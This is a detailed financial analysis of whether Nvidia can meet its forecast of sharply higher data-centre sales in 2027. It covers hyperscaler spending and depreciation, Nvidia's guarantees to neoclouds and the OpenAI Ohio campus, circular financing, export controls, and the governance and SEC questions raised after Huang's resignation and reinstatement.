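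Alphabet is very profitable, but in the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment while its operations brought in $42.3 billion, Rijo reports. It raised $28.7 billion by selling bonds and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and bought back no stock. Part of the shortfall was temporary. Growing inventory, tax payments and other changes in working capital used $17.4 billion, while such changes had added $3.8 billion a year earlier. Operating income, which leaves out these movements of cash, rose 30 percent.

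A larger budget in 2027 would widen the gap between what Alphabet spends and what its operations bring in, but Alphabet could probably cover it, since it raised $41 billion from investors in a single quarter. Its operations brought in about $180 billion over the past year. If that keeps growing by 13 percent a year, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it will be about $209 billion in 2027. A budget 37 percent above this year's $200 billion would then leave a shortfall of $65 billion, and a budget 52 percent higher would leave a shortfall of $95 billion.

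The gap would widen quickly if both rates continued. Alphabet would be about $140 billion short by 2028, even with the slower growth in spending. It could borrow that much for a year or two, but eventually its cash flow would have to grow faster or its spending would have to slow.

Alphabet has already committed much of the money. It has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that haven't started, Fitzgerald reports. The total is $1.08 trillion and stretches past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These contracts make a sudden halt in spending less likely, which is good for suppliers, though they also cover energy and parts for Google's own chips. They also leave Alphabet less room to cut spending if its income falls.

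Meta has fewer ways to earn the money back, because it has no cloud business on the scale of the other three. It reported that operating income fell 37 percent in the third quarter, though without a $10 billion legal settlement it would have risen by about 12 percent. But Gerut reports that Meta also plans to create a new class of stock and move money from its virtual-reality business to AI. Its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion.

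Meta's capital budget understates its commitment to AI because some of its spending won't appear there for years. It has committed to pay for 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion in total, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

#### Depreciation

Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. Each year's portion, called depreciation, reduces that year's profit, so much of the effect on profit comes well after the cash is spent. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49 percent to $8.4 billion in the third quarter, while its capital spending grew more than twice as fast.

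Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last six years, so the $33 billion it spent on them in the third quarter will add about $5.6 billion a year to depreciation. The other $18 billion, which it spent on data centres, will add about $0.9 billion a year if the average building lasts 20 years. Four quarters of such spending would add about $6.5 billion to quarterly depreciation. Alphabet could afford that, since its operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter.

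Burry argued in November 2025 that hyperscalers were overstating their profits by overestimating how long AI equipment would last. If Alphabet's servers lasted three years instead of six, those same four quarters of spending would add another $5.6 billion to quarterly depreciation, or about 14 percent of operating income. Alphabet would still be profitable. More importantly, it would have to replace its equipment twice as often to keep the same capacity, which would help Nvidia for as long as Alphabet could pay.

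Rents for Hopper chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, are rising, which supports the longer estimate. But nobody has yet seen how much a five-year-old AI chip rents for when new ones are plentiful.

#### Revenue from AI

The cloud businesses offer the best evidence that the spending is paying off. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If the increase in operating income lasted a year, it would be worth about $30 billion, compared with Alphabet's total capital spending of about $160 billion over the past four quarters. That is a decent return, especially as some of the equipment isn't running yet and some serves Google's own products. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48 percent.

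The older businesses that pay for much of the investment are doing less well. Google's search revenue grew 12 percent, down from 17 percent in the previous quarter, and Amazon's advertising and its forecast for holiday profits both disappointed analysts, Chittum reports. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the next day, erasing about $500 billion of market value. Investors were at least as worried about search as about capital spending, so the fall doesn't clearly show what they think of AI. But it does make selling new shares more expensive for Alphabet.

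The companies answer that they could earn more with more capacity. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said. Microsoft cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which is consistent with her statement. Google has been renting extra capacity from other cloud companies at higher cost, according to S&P Global (2026). It would have no reason to do that if its own data centres were idle. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to be able to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and told an analyst who asked about the cost that Amazon "can fund this plan."

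This is convincing evidence that customers want more computing at today's prices. It doesn't settle Birmingham's objection that nobody knows what those customers will earn from that computing. A cloud company can sell all its capacity at a profit while some of its customers pay with investors' money, and those customers could cut back quickly if investors stopped funding them.

Meta's plans for Muse show how much the outcome depends on efficiency. Meta told investors that the agent is expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse could then become profitable once it has enough revenue, which would help Meta pay for more chips. But Meta would also need far fewer chips for each user, so it would need to buy twice as many only if Muse had many more users or much more to do.

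## Other buyers and the deals that finance them

Hyperscaler budgets alone probably won't grow fast enough for Nvidia to reach its forecast, so the forecast depends heavily on its other data-centre customers. They bought $47.5 billion of equipment in the quarter to October, 195 percent more than a year earlier. Many of them can't raise enough money on their own credit, so Nvidia invests in some and promises to cover part of what others owe. Critics call this circular financing and suspect it makes demand look stronger than it is.

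### Who the other buyers are

Nvidia groups neoclouds, governments, ordinary companies and labs that build their own data centres in its AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise segment. The segment made up 44 percent of the data-centre business in the October quarter, slightly less than the half that Huang cited in August.

The 195 percent growth is measured from a weak quarter in 2025, when the segment's sales were only about $16 billion, slightly less than in the quarter before. Sales rose about 18 percent between the July and October quarters. If they keep rising at that rate every quarter, they will nearly double from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2028, close to Huang's figure of 100 percent a year. But if Nvidia's share of hyperscaler budgets doesn't change, the other customers will have to buy 116 to 157 percent more for Nvidia to reach its forecast, which would require growth of about 21 to 28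 percent every quarter.

On Nvidia's August call, Kress expected customers other than hyperscalers to provide most of the growth in the October quarter. Instead, hyperscalers contributed about $11 billion of the growth and the other customers less than $8 billion. One quarter is weak evidence when supply limits deliveries, but Nvidia evidently didn't rely on the customers it finances to beat its forecast.

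Neoclouds are probably the largest group in the segment. At Blackwell prices, the 5 gigawatts they were due to add in 2026 would bring Nvidia $125 billion, or about 70 percent of the segment's likely revenue for fiscal 2027. The estimate is rough because some neoclouds also buy from other chipmakers.

Ordinary companies buy far less equipment themselves. Over the twelve months to July, carmakers and their suppliers bought $8 billion of equipment for their own buildings, and financial, manufacturing and health-care companies together bought $7 billion. The whole segment brought in about $72 billion in the last two quarters of that period alone. Ordinary companies also rent computing power from neoclouds, so their share of final demand is larger than their share of purchases.

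AI start-ups also rent computing power, often with investors' money. Kress said that venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, put over $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025. She estimated that about 70 percent of such funding is spent on computing, which would be about $280 billion of the first-half total. This demand could shrink quickly if the funds became more cautious.

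### How Nvidia backs a neocloud

A neocloud has to pay for chips and a building before it can collect any rent. Lenders usually want to see a contract with a large, creditworthy customer who will rent the whole site for years, so a neocloud with Microsoft as its tenant can borrow more easily than one that hopes to rent to fifty start-ups for a few months at a time.

Nvidia's answer, which Kress described in August, is to promise to pay for part of the site's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. The promise gives the neocloud a minimum income, so lenders are willing to fund the project. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the rent above that minimum. Kress didn't give the terms of any particular deal, so the numbers in this example are invented:

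1. A neocloud plans a 100-megawatt data centre for $6 billion, of which $4 billion is for Nvidia equipment. Its owners put in $2 billion.
2. Banks lend the other $4 billion at 8 percent interest. Repaying that over five years costs about $1 billion a year, and running the site costs another $200 million.
3. Nvidia guarantees the neocloud an income of $1.2 billion a year, just enough to cover both. In exchange, it gets 20 percent of any rent above $1.2 billion.
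4. The neocloud buys the equipment, and Nvidia records $4 billion of revenue.

What happens next depends on the rent:

| Rent in one year | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives | Left for the neocloud's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0 billion | Nothing | $160 million | $640 million |
| $1.2 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $0.7 billion | $500 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | $1.2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

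With a gross margin of 72.5 percent, Nvidia earns $2.9 billion on the equipment. If rents stayed at $0.7 billion for five years, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion and still make a small profit. If nobody rented the site at all, it would pay $6 billion, more than it received for the equipment, although it could use the computing capacity for its own research.

The guarantee is therefore a reasonable bet on one data centre. Making many such bets at once is riskier, because rents would probably fall at most neoclouds at the same time. Nvidia would then owe money on its guarantees just as customers stopped ordering new chips. Its results would also show the revenue from these deals years before any losses.

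### How much Nvidia has promised

| Form of support | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could pay under guarantees | $108.5 billion | August |
| Most it could pay under guarantees | $118 billion | 25 October |
| Agreements with cloud providers and data-centre leases | $102 billion | 25 October |
| Investments in AI labs | Nearly $50 billion | August |
| Outside capital that Nvidia and its partners hope to raise | Over $500 billion | August |

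These amounts shouldn't be added together, because the $500 billion is a fundraising target and the guarantees are the most Nvidia could have to pay. The $500 billion would come from investors recruited by six firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That isn't very reassuring, because up to $105 billion of the guaranteed total is for a campus in Ohio where no data centre has opened yet.

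The guarantees for everything except Ohio are still small, but they almost quadrupled in a quarter, from about $3.5 billion to $13 billion. Nvidia's full report for the October quarter should explain the increase, but the company has delayed it because of weaknesses in its financial controls (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*).

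Other counts are larger because they include more kinds of promise. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, cites The Information's analysis of Nvidia's filings, which put the company's support for neoclouds and other large customers at more than $170 billion in July. That total included promises to buy computing capacity and over $7 billion invested directly in AI cloud companies. The analysis, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, called Nvidia "something of a central bank" for these customers. The investor Tunguz (2026) reached $581 billion, but that total includes Nvidia's supply commitments, which don't finance customers.

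Tunguz also pointed out that customers were taking longer to pay. The average wait rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, and customers owed Nvidia $63 billion. At that quarter's rate of sales, the extra 15 days added about $16 billion of credit. Kress said this was because Nvidia had given longer terms to some customers with strong credit ratings for large orders to be shipped over several quarters. If so, the delay is poor evidence that weak customers are struggling to pay.

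### The OpenAI campus in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own it, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option to back another 3.75.

The deal shrank during negotiations. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee, plus $350 billion to finance chips. By 14 August the guarantee had fallen below $120 billion, and three days later the companies signed for $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

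They also changed what Nvidia would be guaranteeing. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the final version to a car lease, in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount when the driver returns it. Nvidia pays only after several other things have happened:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same rent.
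3. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays the difference if the proceeds are less than the guaranteed value, up to the $105 billion limit.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

Suppose the guaranteed value of some of the buildings is $20 billion and SB Energy can sell them for only $14 billion. Nvidia would pay the $6 billion difference and could then claim that amount from OpenAI. The claim would be worth little, since OpenAI would already have failed to pay its rent. The resale value protects Nvidia better, but OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump, when other data centres were also for sale.

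The guarantee is slightly broader than Dina's headline suggests. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says it covers defined portions of lease and power payments, as well as the site's remaining value. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* also lists transmission costs. In every account, the guarantee covers the site and its power supply, not the chips.

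Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at the campus to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At a gross margin of 72.5 percent, the first generation would produce a gross profit of $109 billion to $145 billion, more than the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee. Nvidia also gets exclusivity in the part of the campus it is backing, so OpenAI can't use Jalapeño, the chip it is developing, there. The guarantee is therefore partly a way to keep out competitors, which makes commercial sense even if OpenAI would have bought plenty of Nvidia's chips without it.

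Little of this affects sales in 2027. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, and the later phases need new power plants and transmission lines. Nvidia's guarantee takes effect in stages as the buildings open between 2028 and 2030. When SB Energy signed, it hadn't settled how to finance the project (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, 2026). In November, Kress said the guarantee would apply only once the financing, land, power and purchases of computing equipment were under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

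So the deal that attracts most of the criticism barely affects whether Nvidia can sell twice as many chips next year. Nvidia's investments in the labs matter more for 2027, and so might its promise to support the credit of another, unnamed lab for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing. At Vera Rubin prices, that much computing would bring Nvidia up to $80 billion, though Kress didn't say when the lab would buy it.

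### The charge of circular financing

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. If the lab does well, Nvidia has bought a valuable stake for the cost of making the chips. If it fails, Nvidia has in effect given the chips away, but the sale will already have counted towards its growth.

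A guarantee works less directly, because banks and other investors provide the money. But if they would not have lent without Nvidia's guarantee, the sale depends on Nvidia's credit as well as the customer's need for chips.

Birmingham thinks investors noticed this in July. His evidence, which Gerut quotes, is the price of credit-default swaps, a kind of insurance against a company failing to repay its debts. When reports of the $250 billion guarantee appeared, the annual price of five-year cover on $10 million of Nvidia's debt rose from $40,000 to $82,000 (40 to 82 basis points). Birmingham wrote that Nvidia's shares also lost $250 billion in value, and that even after the guarantee fell to $105 billion, "the market read this as less demand and not less risk."

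The higher price, 82 basis points, still implied only about a 1.4 percent chance of default a year, up from 0.7 percent, assuming lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking on risk. Nvidia made $77.5 billion of operating profit in the October quarter, and at that rate about five months' profit could cover the full $118 billion of guarantees.

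The fall in the share price fits Birmingham's argument better. The guarantee would have cost shareholders $250 billion only if Nvidia expected to pay all of it, and nobody thought that likely. Perhaps shareholders inferred that OpenAI couldn't pay for its plans and that Nvidia was less sure of demand than it had claimed. But chip shares had been falling for weeks in July, so the guarantee may explain only part of the loss.

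Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that investors were right to worry about circular financing, but that some of it was inevitable with so few companies involved. She said the real test was whether the investments would earn decent returns.

#### Kress's reply

Kress brought up the accusation herself in August. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." One of her arguments was that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits," meaning banks and other outside lenders decide for themselves whether to lend to a project.

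That is true but weaker than it sounds, because a bank could approve the loan in the neocloud example without any view on how much people will use AI. It could rely on Nvidia's guarantee, which covers the running costs and the loan repayments even if nobody rents the site.

Investors who buy shares in a neocloud have less protection, so their judgement is more informative. In October, Firmus, an Australian neocloud that Kress had named in August as an example of worldwide demand, abandoned a planned stock-market listing. It had hoped to raise up to $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. Dina reports that John Pearce, the investment chief of a large Australian pension fund, said Firmus had a compelling story but not "a compelling valuation". Nvidia, which already owned shares in Firmus, was in talks at the time to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more.

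Pearce objected to the price, and Firmus might have sold its shares at a lower one. Still, independent investors had assessed the deal and declined, and Nvidia was considering whether to supply money that they wouldn't. In the same week, Huang told CNBC that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts". He may well have been right that customers wanted to rent from them, but neoclouds can have more customers than they can serve and still be unable to raise the money to expand.

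Kress's argument that the chips can be redeployed is stronger. Almost any AI company can use Nvidia's chips, and rents for old ones are rising, so a lender who seized a data centre today would soon find a tenant. The argument works well if one customer fails for its own reasons, but badly in a general slump, when every owner would be trying to redeploy chips at once.

She also argued that the exposure was limited, because the labs concerned would contribute "roughly a quarter of our business next year". Her wording makes this less comforting, because the quarter refers to the labs for which Nvidia expects to "leverage our balance sheet", meaning use its own money or credit. She said the rest of the computing would go to customers that have investment-grade credit or are backed by a company that does.

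A quarter of the $741 billion that Nvidia now forecasts for fiscal 2028 is about $185 billion. According to 东方财富网, Kress said in November that the leading labs would provide about 15 percent of this year's data-centre revenue, or roughly $59 billion. If she was describing the same labs and counting their purchases the same way, their contribution will triple, and the increase will account for about 40 percent of the growth Nvidia expects. She may have used a broader definition in August, perhaps including chips that the labs rent through cloud companies, so their true share of the growth could be smaller. But Nvidia's expected growth depends much more on the labs it supports than its current sales do.

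### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay

Nvidia agrees with its critics that the labs can't finance their plans alone. Kress said the labs were growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support". She and the critics disagree about whether the labs will eventually earn enough to pay for the computing.

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that the labs will be able to pay for Nvidia's chips. Its annual rate is $81 billion, which is more than all the leading labs together are likely to contribute to Nvidia's revenue this year. It is also well above the nearly $50 billion that Nvidia has invested in labs over several years, so Anthropic isn't just passing Nvidia's money back to it. But revenue also has to cover staff, research and other suppliers' chips, and an annual rate based on a recent month can be much higher than what a company earned over the past year.

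The labs don't have to pay the full price of the chips up front if someone else buys the equipment and rents it to them. The rent on a one-gigawatt site that costs $60 billion would be about $12 billion a year, before electricity, if investors want an 8 percent annual return and expect to recover the cost of the Nvidia equipment over five years and the rest over twenty.

Kress's estimate implies $185 billion of equipment for fiscal 2028, which would fill about 4.6 gigawatts of data center capacity and cost the labs about $56 billion a year in rent. That looks manageable for a group that includes Anthropic, especially if its revenue keeps rising. But if the labs added the same amount in each of the next two years, their annual rent would reach $112 billion and then $168 billion, and their revenue would have to keep rising by tens of billions of dollars a year to cover it.

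OpenAI's plans are the hardest to pay for. Its existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing by 2030, which would cost about $145 billion a year to rent at Vera Rubin prices. Some of that capacity is older and cheaper, so the real figure should be lower. Even so, OpenAI would probably need considerably more revenue than Anthropic has now just to pay the rent. Its lease in Ohio runs for 20 years, and nobody knows what OpenAI will earn in the 2040s, which helps explain why SB Energy wanted a guarantee.

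Huang expected two of the labs Nvidia has invested in to go public soon. Selling shares would let them buy chips before their profits could cover the cost, but it would also make Nvidia's sales depend more on stock market sentiment. The labs can probably pay for their 2027 purchases if investors keep funding them. Whether they can keep increasing their purchases after that depends on revenue they haven't earned yet.

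### Government buyers

Governments seem less likely than start-ups to run out of money, and many want AI data centres on their own territory. Nvidia's "sovereign" business, which covers national AI projects, more than tripled in the year to July, though Kress gave no dollar figure.

Most of those sales go through regional neoclouds. A government may offer a local company land and electricity that it would not give a foreign hyperscaler, and the local company then buys the chips. In Japan, for example, Nvidia is working with a national AI company called Noetra. These arrangements give Nvidia buyers that hyperscalers can't easily replace, but many of these buyers have to borrow, like other neoclouds. Political support doesn't guarantee that investors will lend, and a government project can easily slip by a year.

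Europe's seven planned gigafactories would together need about 700,000 chips, or 5 to 9 percent of the GPUs Nvidia might ship in fiscal 2028. At $75,000 to $113,000 per Vera Rubin GPU, the chips would cost between $53 billion and $79 billion. The European Commission's budget of about €30 billion wouldn't cover that. It would pay for most of the chips if the sites used Blackwell GPUs at about $50,000 each, but would leave nothing for the buildings.

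The timetable is also too slow to help in 2027. Constantin reports that the Commission opened its call for tenders on 30 July 2026. Applicants still have to win, raise private money, find power and build. Some might install their first chips quickly in existing buildings, but most of the 700,000 will come later, if the Commission finds the money. Europe also plans to buy on the open market, so its sites will compete for chips with customers who ordered earlier.

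### China and the new export controls

China isn't part of the forecast. Nvidia sold some older H200 chips there in the July quarter under American export licences, but they made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, or under $900 million. They earned a lower margin than its other products. Kress said Nvidia's outlook assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China, and the company repeated that assumption for the fourth quarter.

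Chinese sales could therefore only add to the forecast. They probably wouldn't add much in 2027, because any new chips sent to China would need memory and other parts that Nvidia could use for customers elsewhere.

The United States announced new export controls in November, and Eastmoney listed them among the main uncertainties facing Nvidia. On 17 November, Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security. Kress reaffirmed the forecast on 1 December despite the new rules, EconoTimes reports.

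The forecast already leaves out China, so rules that only block sales there can't reduce it. The greater risk is to neoclouds in other countries. Members of Congress are asking whether Chinese users have gained access to advanced chips, which they could do by renting them from a data centre abroad. If the government responded by restricting sales to more countries or requiring stricter checks on tenants, it could slow the regional neoclouds that provide most of Nvidia's government business.

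Nvidia could sell chips affected by new rules to other buyers for as long as the shortage lasted. If demand doubles, the rules would have to remove more than $100 billion of it before Nvidia ran short of buyers. The rules could do more damage if customers have padded their forecasts, or if Nvidia were barred from delivering systems it had already built for a particular customer.

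## How far Nvidia's figures and forecasts can be relied on

Nvidia has usually sold more than it forecast. But outsiders can't see the customer plans and supply contracts behind its forecasts, so they have to trust the managers who can. Since November, they have had reasons to trust those managers less. Huang resigned after reports of relationships he hadn't disclosed to the board, then returned eleven days later. The press reported that American regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting, and the company disclosed serious flaws in its financial controls. So far, nobody has shown that its sales figures are wrong.

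### Huang's two long-range forecasts

In October 2025, Huang said Nvidia had $500 billion of orders for its AI chips through 2026. In March 2026, he forecast at least $1 trillion of revenue from Blackwell and Vera Rubin through 2027, Axios reports. The two figures may not cover the same products. *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion* (Nellis and Cherney, 2026) reports that the March figure excludes networking chips and the processors based on Groq's technology.

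The table compares these forecasts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue since fiscal 2026 began in late January 2025. The first row is mostly reported revenue, while the other two use Nvidia's own forecasts.

| Period | Data-centre revenue | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| To October 2026 | About $465 billion | $465 billion |
| Rest of 2026 | About $80 billion | $545 billion |
| 2027, with 75 percent growth | About $660 billion | $1.2 trillion |

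The October 2025 forecast should come true if it included networking equipment. If it didn't, Nvidia will probably finish 2026 about 8 percent below it, because networking made up roughly 16 percent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025.

The $1 trillion forecast is harder to meet than it sounds. Taking 16 percent off $1.2 trillion leaves about $1.01 trillion, and some of that came from older Hopper chips, which Huang wasn't counting. To reach the forecast, Nvidia would therefore need to grow by at least 70 percent in 2027, about what Kress forecast in August. By saying "at least" $1 trillion, Huang left little room for a disappointing year, even though Nvidia had already earned about a sixth of that amount when he spoke.

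Neither forecast gives a separate number for 2027. Subtracting $500 billion from $1 trillion would give the wrong figure for that year if only the first forecast included networking.

### Quarterly forecasts and the October results

Nvidia's record is clearer for quarterly revenue, which was about 5 percent above its forecast in three consecutive quarters. It forecast $54 billion for the quarter to October 2025 and reported $57.0 billion. It forecast $65 billion for the next quarter and reported $68.1 billion, then forecast $78 billion for the one after and reported $81.6 billion.

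Nvidia beat its forecast by more in the quarter to October 2026. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 7 percent above its own forecast of $108 billion and 6 percent above the $109 billion that analysts expected, according to Oreskovic. Revenue grew 103 percent from a year earlier and operating profit grew 115 percent. Nvidia also reported that it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases during the quarter. A company that invented its sales would struggle to keep paying out that much cash, though it could borrow to do so for a while.

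Net income, the profit after tax and all other items, is a less reliable guide to chip sales. It rose 9 percent from the July quarter to the October quarter, while operating profit rose 22 percent. Net income was unusually high in the July quarter, at 94 percent of operating profit compared with 84 percent in the October quarter, probably because Nvidia's stakes in other companies had gained value. Such gains don't come from selling chips, and they can disappear in a slump.

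Nvidia beats its forecast every quarter, which suggests that it sets forecasts it expects to beat. That makes its $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January more reliable, as does the fact that most of the chips were already in production when Kress announced it. The quarterly record is less useful for judging the forecast of 75 percent growth in fiscal 2028, because Nvidia had never published a year-ahead growth forecast before August and so has no record of meeting one.

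Nvidia has also missed a quarterly forecast by 17 percent. In May 2022 it predicted revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter to July, but revenue was $6.7 billion because demand for gaming chips had suddenly dropped. Customers had been queuing for those chips a year before. The present shortage makes the fiscal 2028 forecast safer, but only while it lasts, and the earlier shortage turned into a surplus within three months.

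### Huang's resignation and return

Anyone who believes Huang's forecast that Nvidia will sell twice as many chips in 2027 is relying partly on his word. The events of November are relevant to how far he can be trusted.

On 8 November, Nvidia's board opened an investigation into Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. He resigned on 12 November. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies suspect her of spying for China. China denies this and Megaspeed says it operates lawfully, according to AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he hadn't disclosed the affair to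 the board.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia said that the directors had voted unanimously, that they were satisfied with his candour, and that senior American officials had given them confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Harvey Jones, had said on the earnings call six days earlier that it didn't intend to reinstate him. President Trump said he had convinced the board. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Trump, Vice President Vance and other officials had pressured the directors.

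The board's lawyers hadn't finished their investigation when he returned. Investors therefore have the directors' opinion of his candour, which the board reportedly formed under political pressure, but not the findings that might support it.

Huang's statements about smuggling are a separate reason for caution. At the Senate hearing, he said he believed that customers, not Nvidia, were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. News Made Clear's *Nvidia shares fall as filing delay exposes financial control weaknesses* (2026) cites PolitiFact's finding that he said in May 2025 there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted. He may have learned more since then. He also told the senators that Nvidia's own investigation had found no evidence that Megaspeed transferred chips to Chinese companies. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and haven't announced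 a conclusion.

The revenue forecast depends less on Huang personally than his remark in Scotland does. Kress raised the forecast to 75 percent while he was gone, when she could have cited his absence as a reason to withdraw it. Nvidia's planners evidently expected the same orders and deliveries under a different chief executive.

### What the SEC is reported to be examining

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, had opened a civil inquiry that included whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. Three days later, Reuters reported that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. Neither Reuters nor The New York Times could establish which ones, according to *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008* (Dina, 2026). One of the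 Times's sources said the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. The SEC declined to comment, and Nvidia didn't respond to either outlet.

Both reports say Nvidia changed how it assigns revenue to countries. Until 2025 it used the customer's billing address. It now uses the country where the customer is headquartered, and Singapore no longer appears in the breakdown. Revenue billed to Singapore had risen 70 percent to $104 billion, almost half of Nvidia's worldwide sales, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cites. The Times says Nvidia made the change after the newspaper's October 2025 article about Megaspeed.

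Suppose an American cloud company orders $10 billion of servers through its Singapore office and installs them in Malaysia. Nvidia would have listed that revenue under Singapore with its old method, and lists it under the United States with its new one. Neither method shows where the chips are or changes total revenue. Nvidia has long said that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoices and that it ships almost all of those products elsewhere, so the high Singapore figure had an innocent explanation.

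The change therefore can't have inflated Nvidia's growth, but it removed a number that might have led investors to ask who was buying through Singapore. If some of those buyers were passing chips to China, tighter enforcement could end their orders, and investors would have had less warning. AFP reports that it is unclear whether the SEC's inquiry is related to the change.

Other accounting issues could matter more. If Nvidia had recorded sales too early, for example, the baseline for next year's growth would be too high. None of these reports contains that accusation. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026) quotes Reuters as saying that many investigations close without enforcement action. Reuters also reports that investors are concerned about circular financing and that Kress had promised Nvidia would be far more selective about such deals.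 Being more selective should reduce the risk to shareholders, but it may also reduce Nvidia's sales.

In May 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle SEC charges that it hadn't told investors how much of its growth in gaming chip sales during fiscal 2018 came from people using the chips to mine cryptocurrency. It neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's complaint was that investors couldn't tell how likely those sales were to continue, not that the sales were fictitious. Shareholders now have the same question about sales to customers that Nvidia finances.

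### The late filing and the material weaknesses

American companies usually announce quarterly results in a press release and then file a longer report, the 10-Q, with the SEC. The release gives the main totals, and the 10-Q adds notes on subjects such as guarantees, supply commitments, large customers and legal risks. Nvidia normally publishes both on the same day, but on 17 November it published only the results.

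On 1 December, Kress told the UBS conference that Nvidia still expected to file on time, and she reaffirmed the 75 percent forecast. On 4 December, the day of the deadline, Nvidia notified the SEC that it couldn't file on time. The missed deadline gives little reason to doubt the forecast, because the delay had causes that Kress couldn't fully foresee. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the most likely cause was that Nvidia needed to add disclosures after Huang's testimony to Congress, Inquisitr reports.

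Nvidia also disclosed several material weaknesses in its financial controls, which are the checks a company uses to prevent or catch accounting errors, such as having one person approve a payment and another record it. A weakness is material if there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error could get past those checks. A company can have a material weakness even if its accounts are accurate.

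Nvidia's weaknesses are in its managers' conduct and in how information moved within the company. Bomey quotes Nvidia's statement that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy required. Staff also failed to tell the right people the outcomes of earlier internal reports about a former executive. News Made Clear adds that Nvidia found problems in how it handled staff hotline reports and passed information to its finance staff.

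Undisclosed relationships can affect a company's accounts as well as its reputation. If a sales executive is close to someone at a customer, accountants need to check that the customer didn't get unusual prices or extra time to pay, which they can't do if they don't know about the relationship. The board's investigation now covers the relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of field operations, and a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. The investigators are looking at whether Puri broke company policy. Nvidia hasn't identified any sale that the relationship affected.

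Nvidia is also reviewing some shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan to check whether they complied with American rules and whether they affect its accounts. This bears more directly on its revenue than the other matters do, but Nvidia hasn't said how large the shipments were.

#### Whether past accounts contain errors

Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused misstatements in its previously issued financial statements. But it withdrew management's conclusion that its controls were effective in January 2026, and it told investors not to rely on the report on those controls by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. It did not withdraw its reliance on the auditor's separate opinion on whether its accounts were fairly stated.

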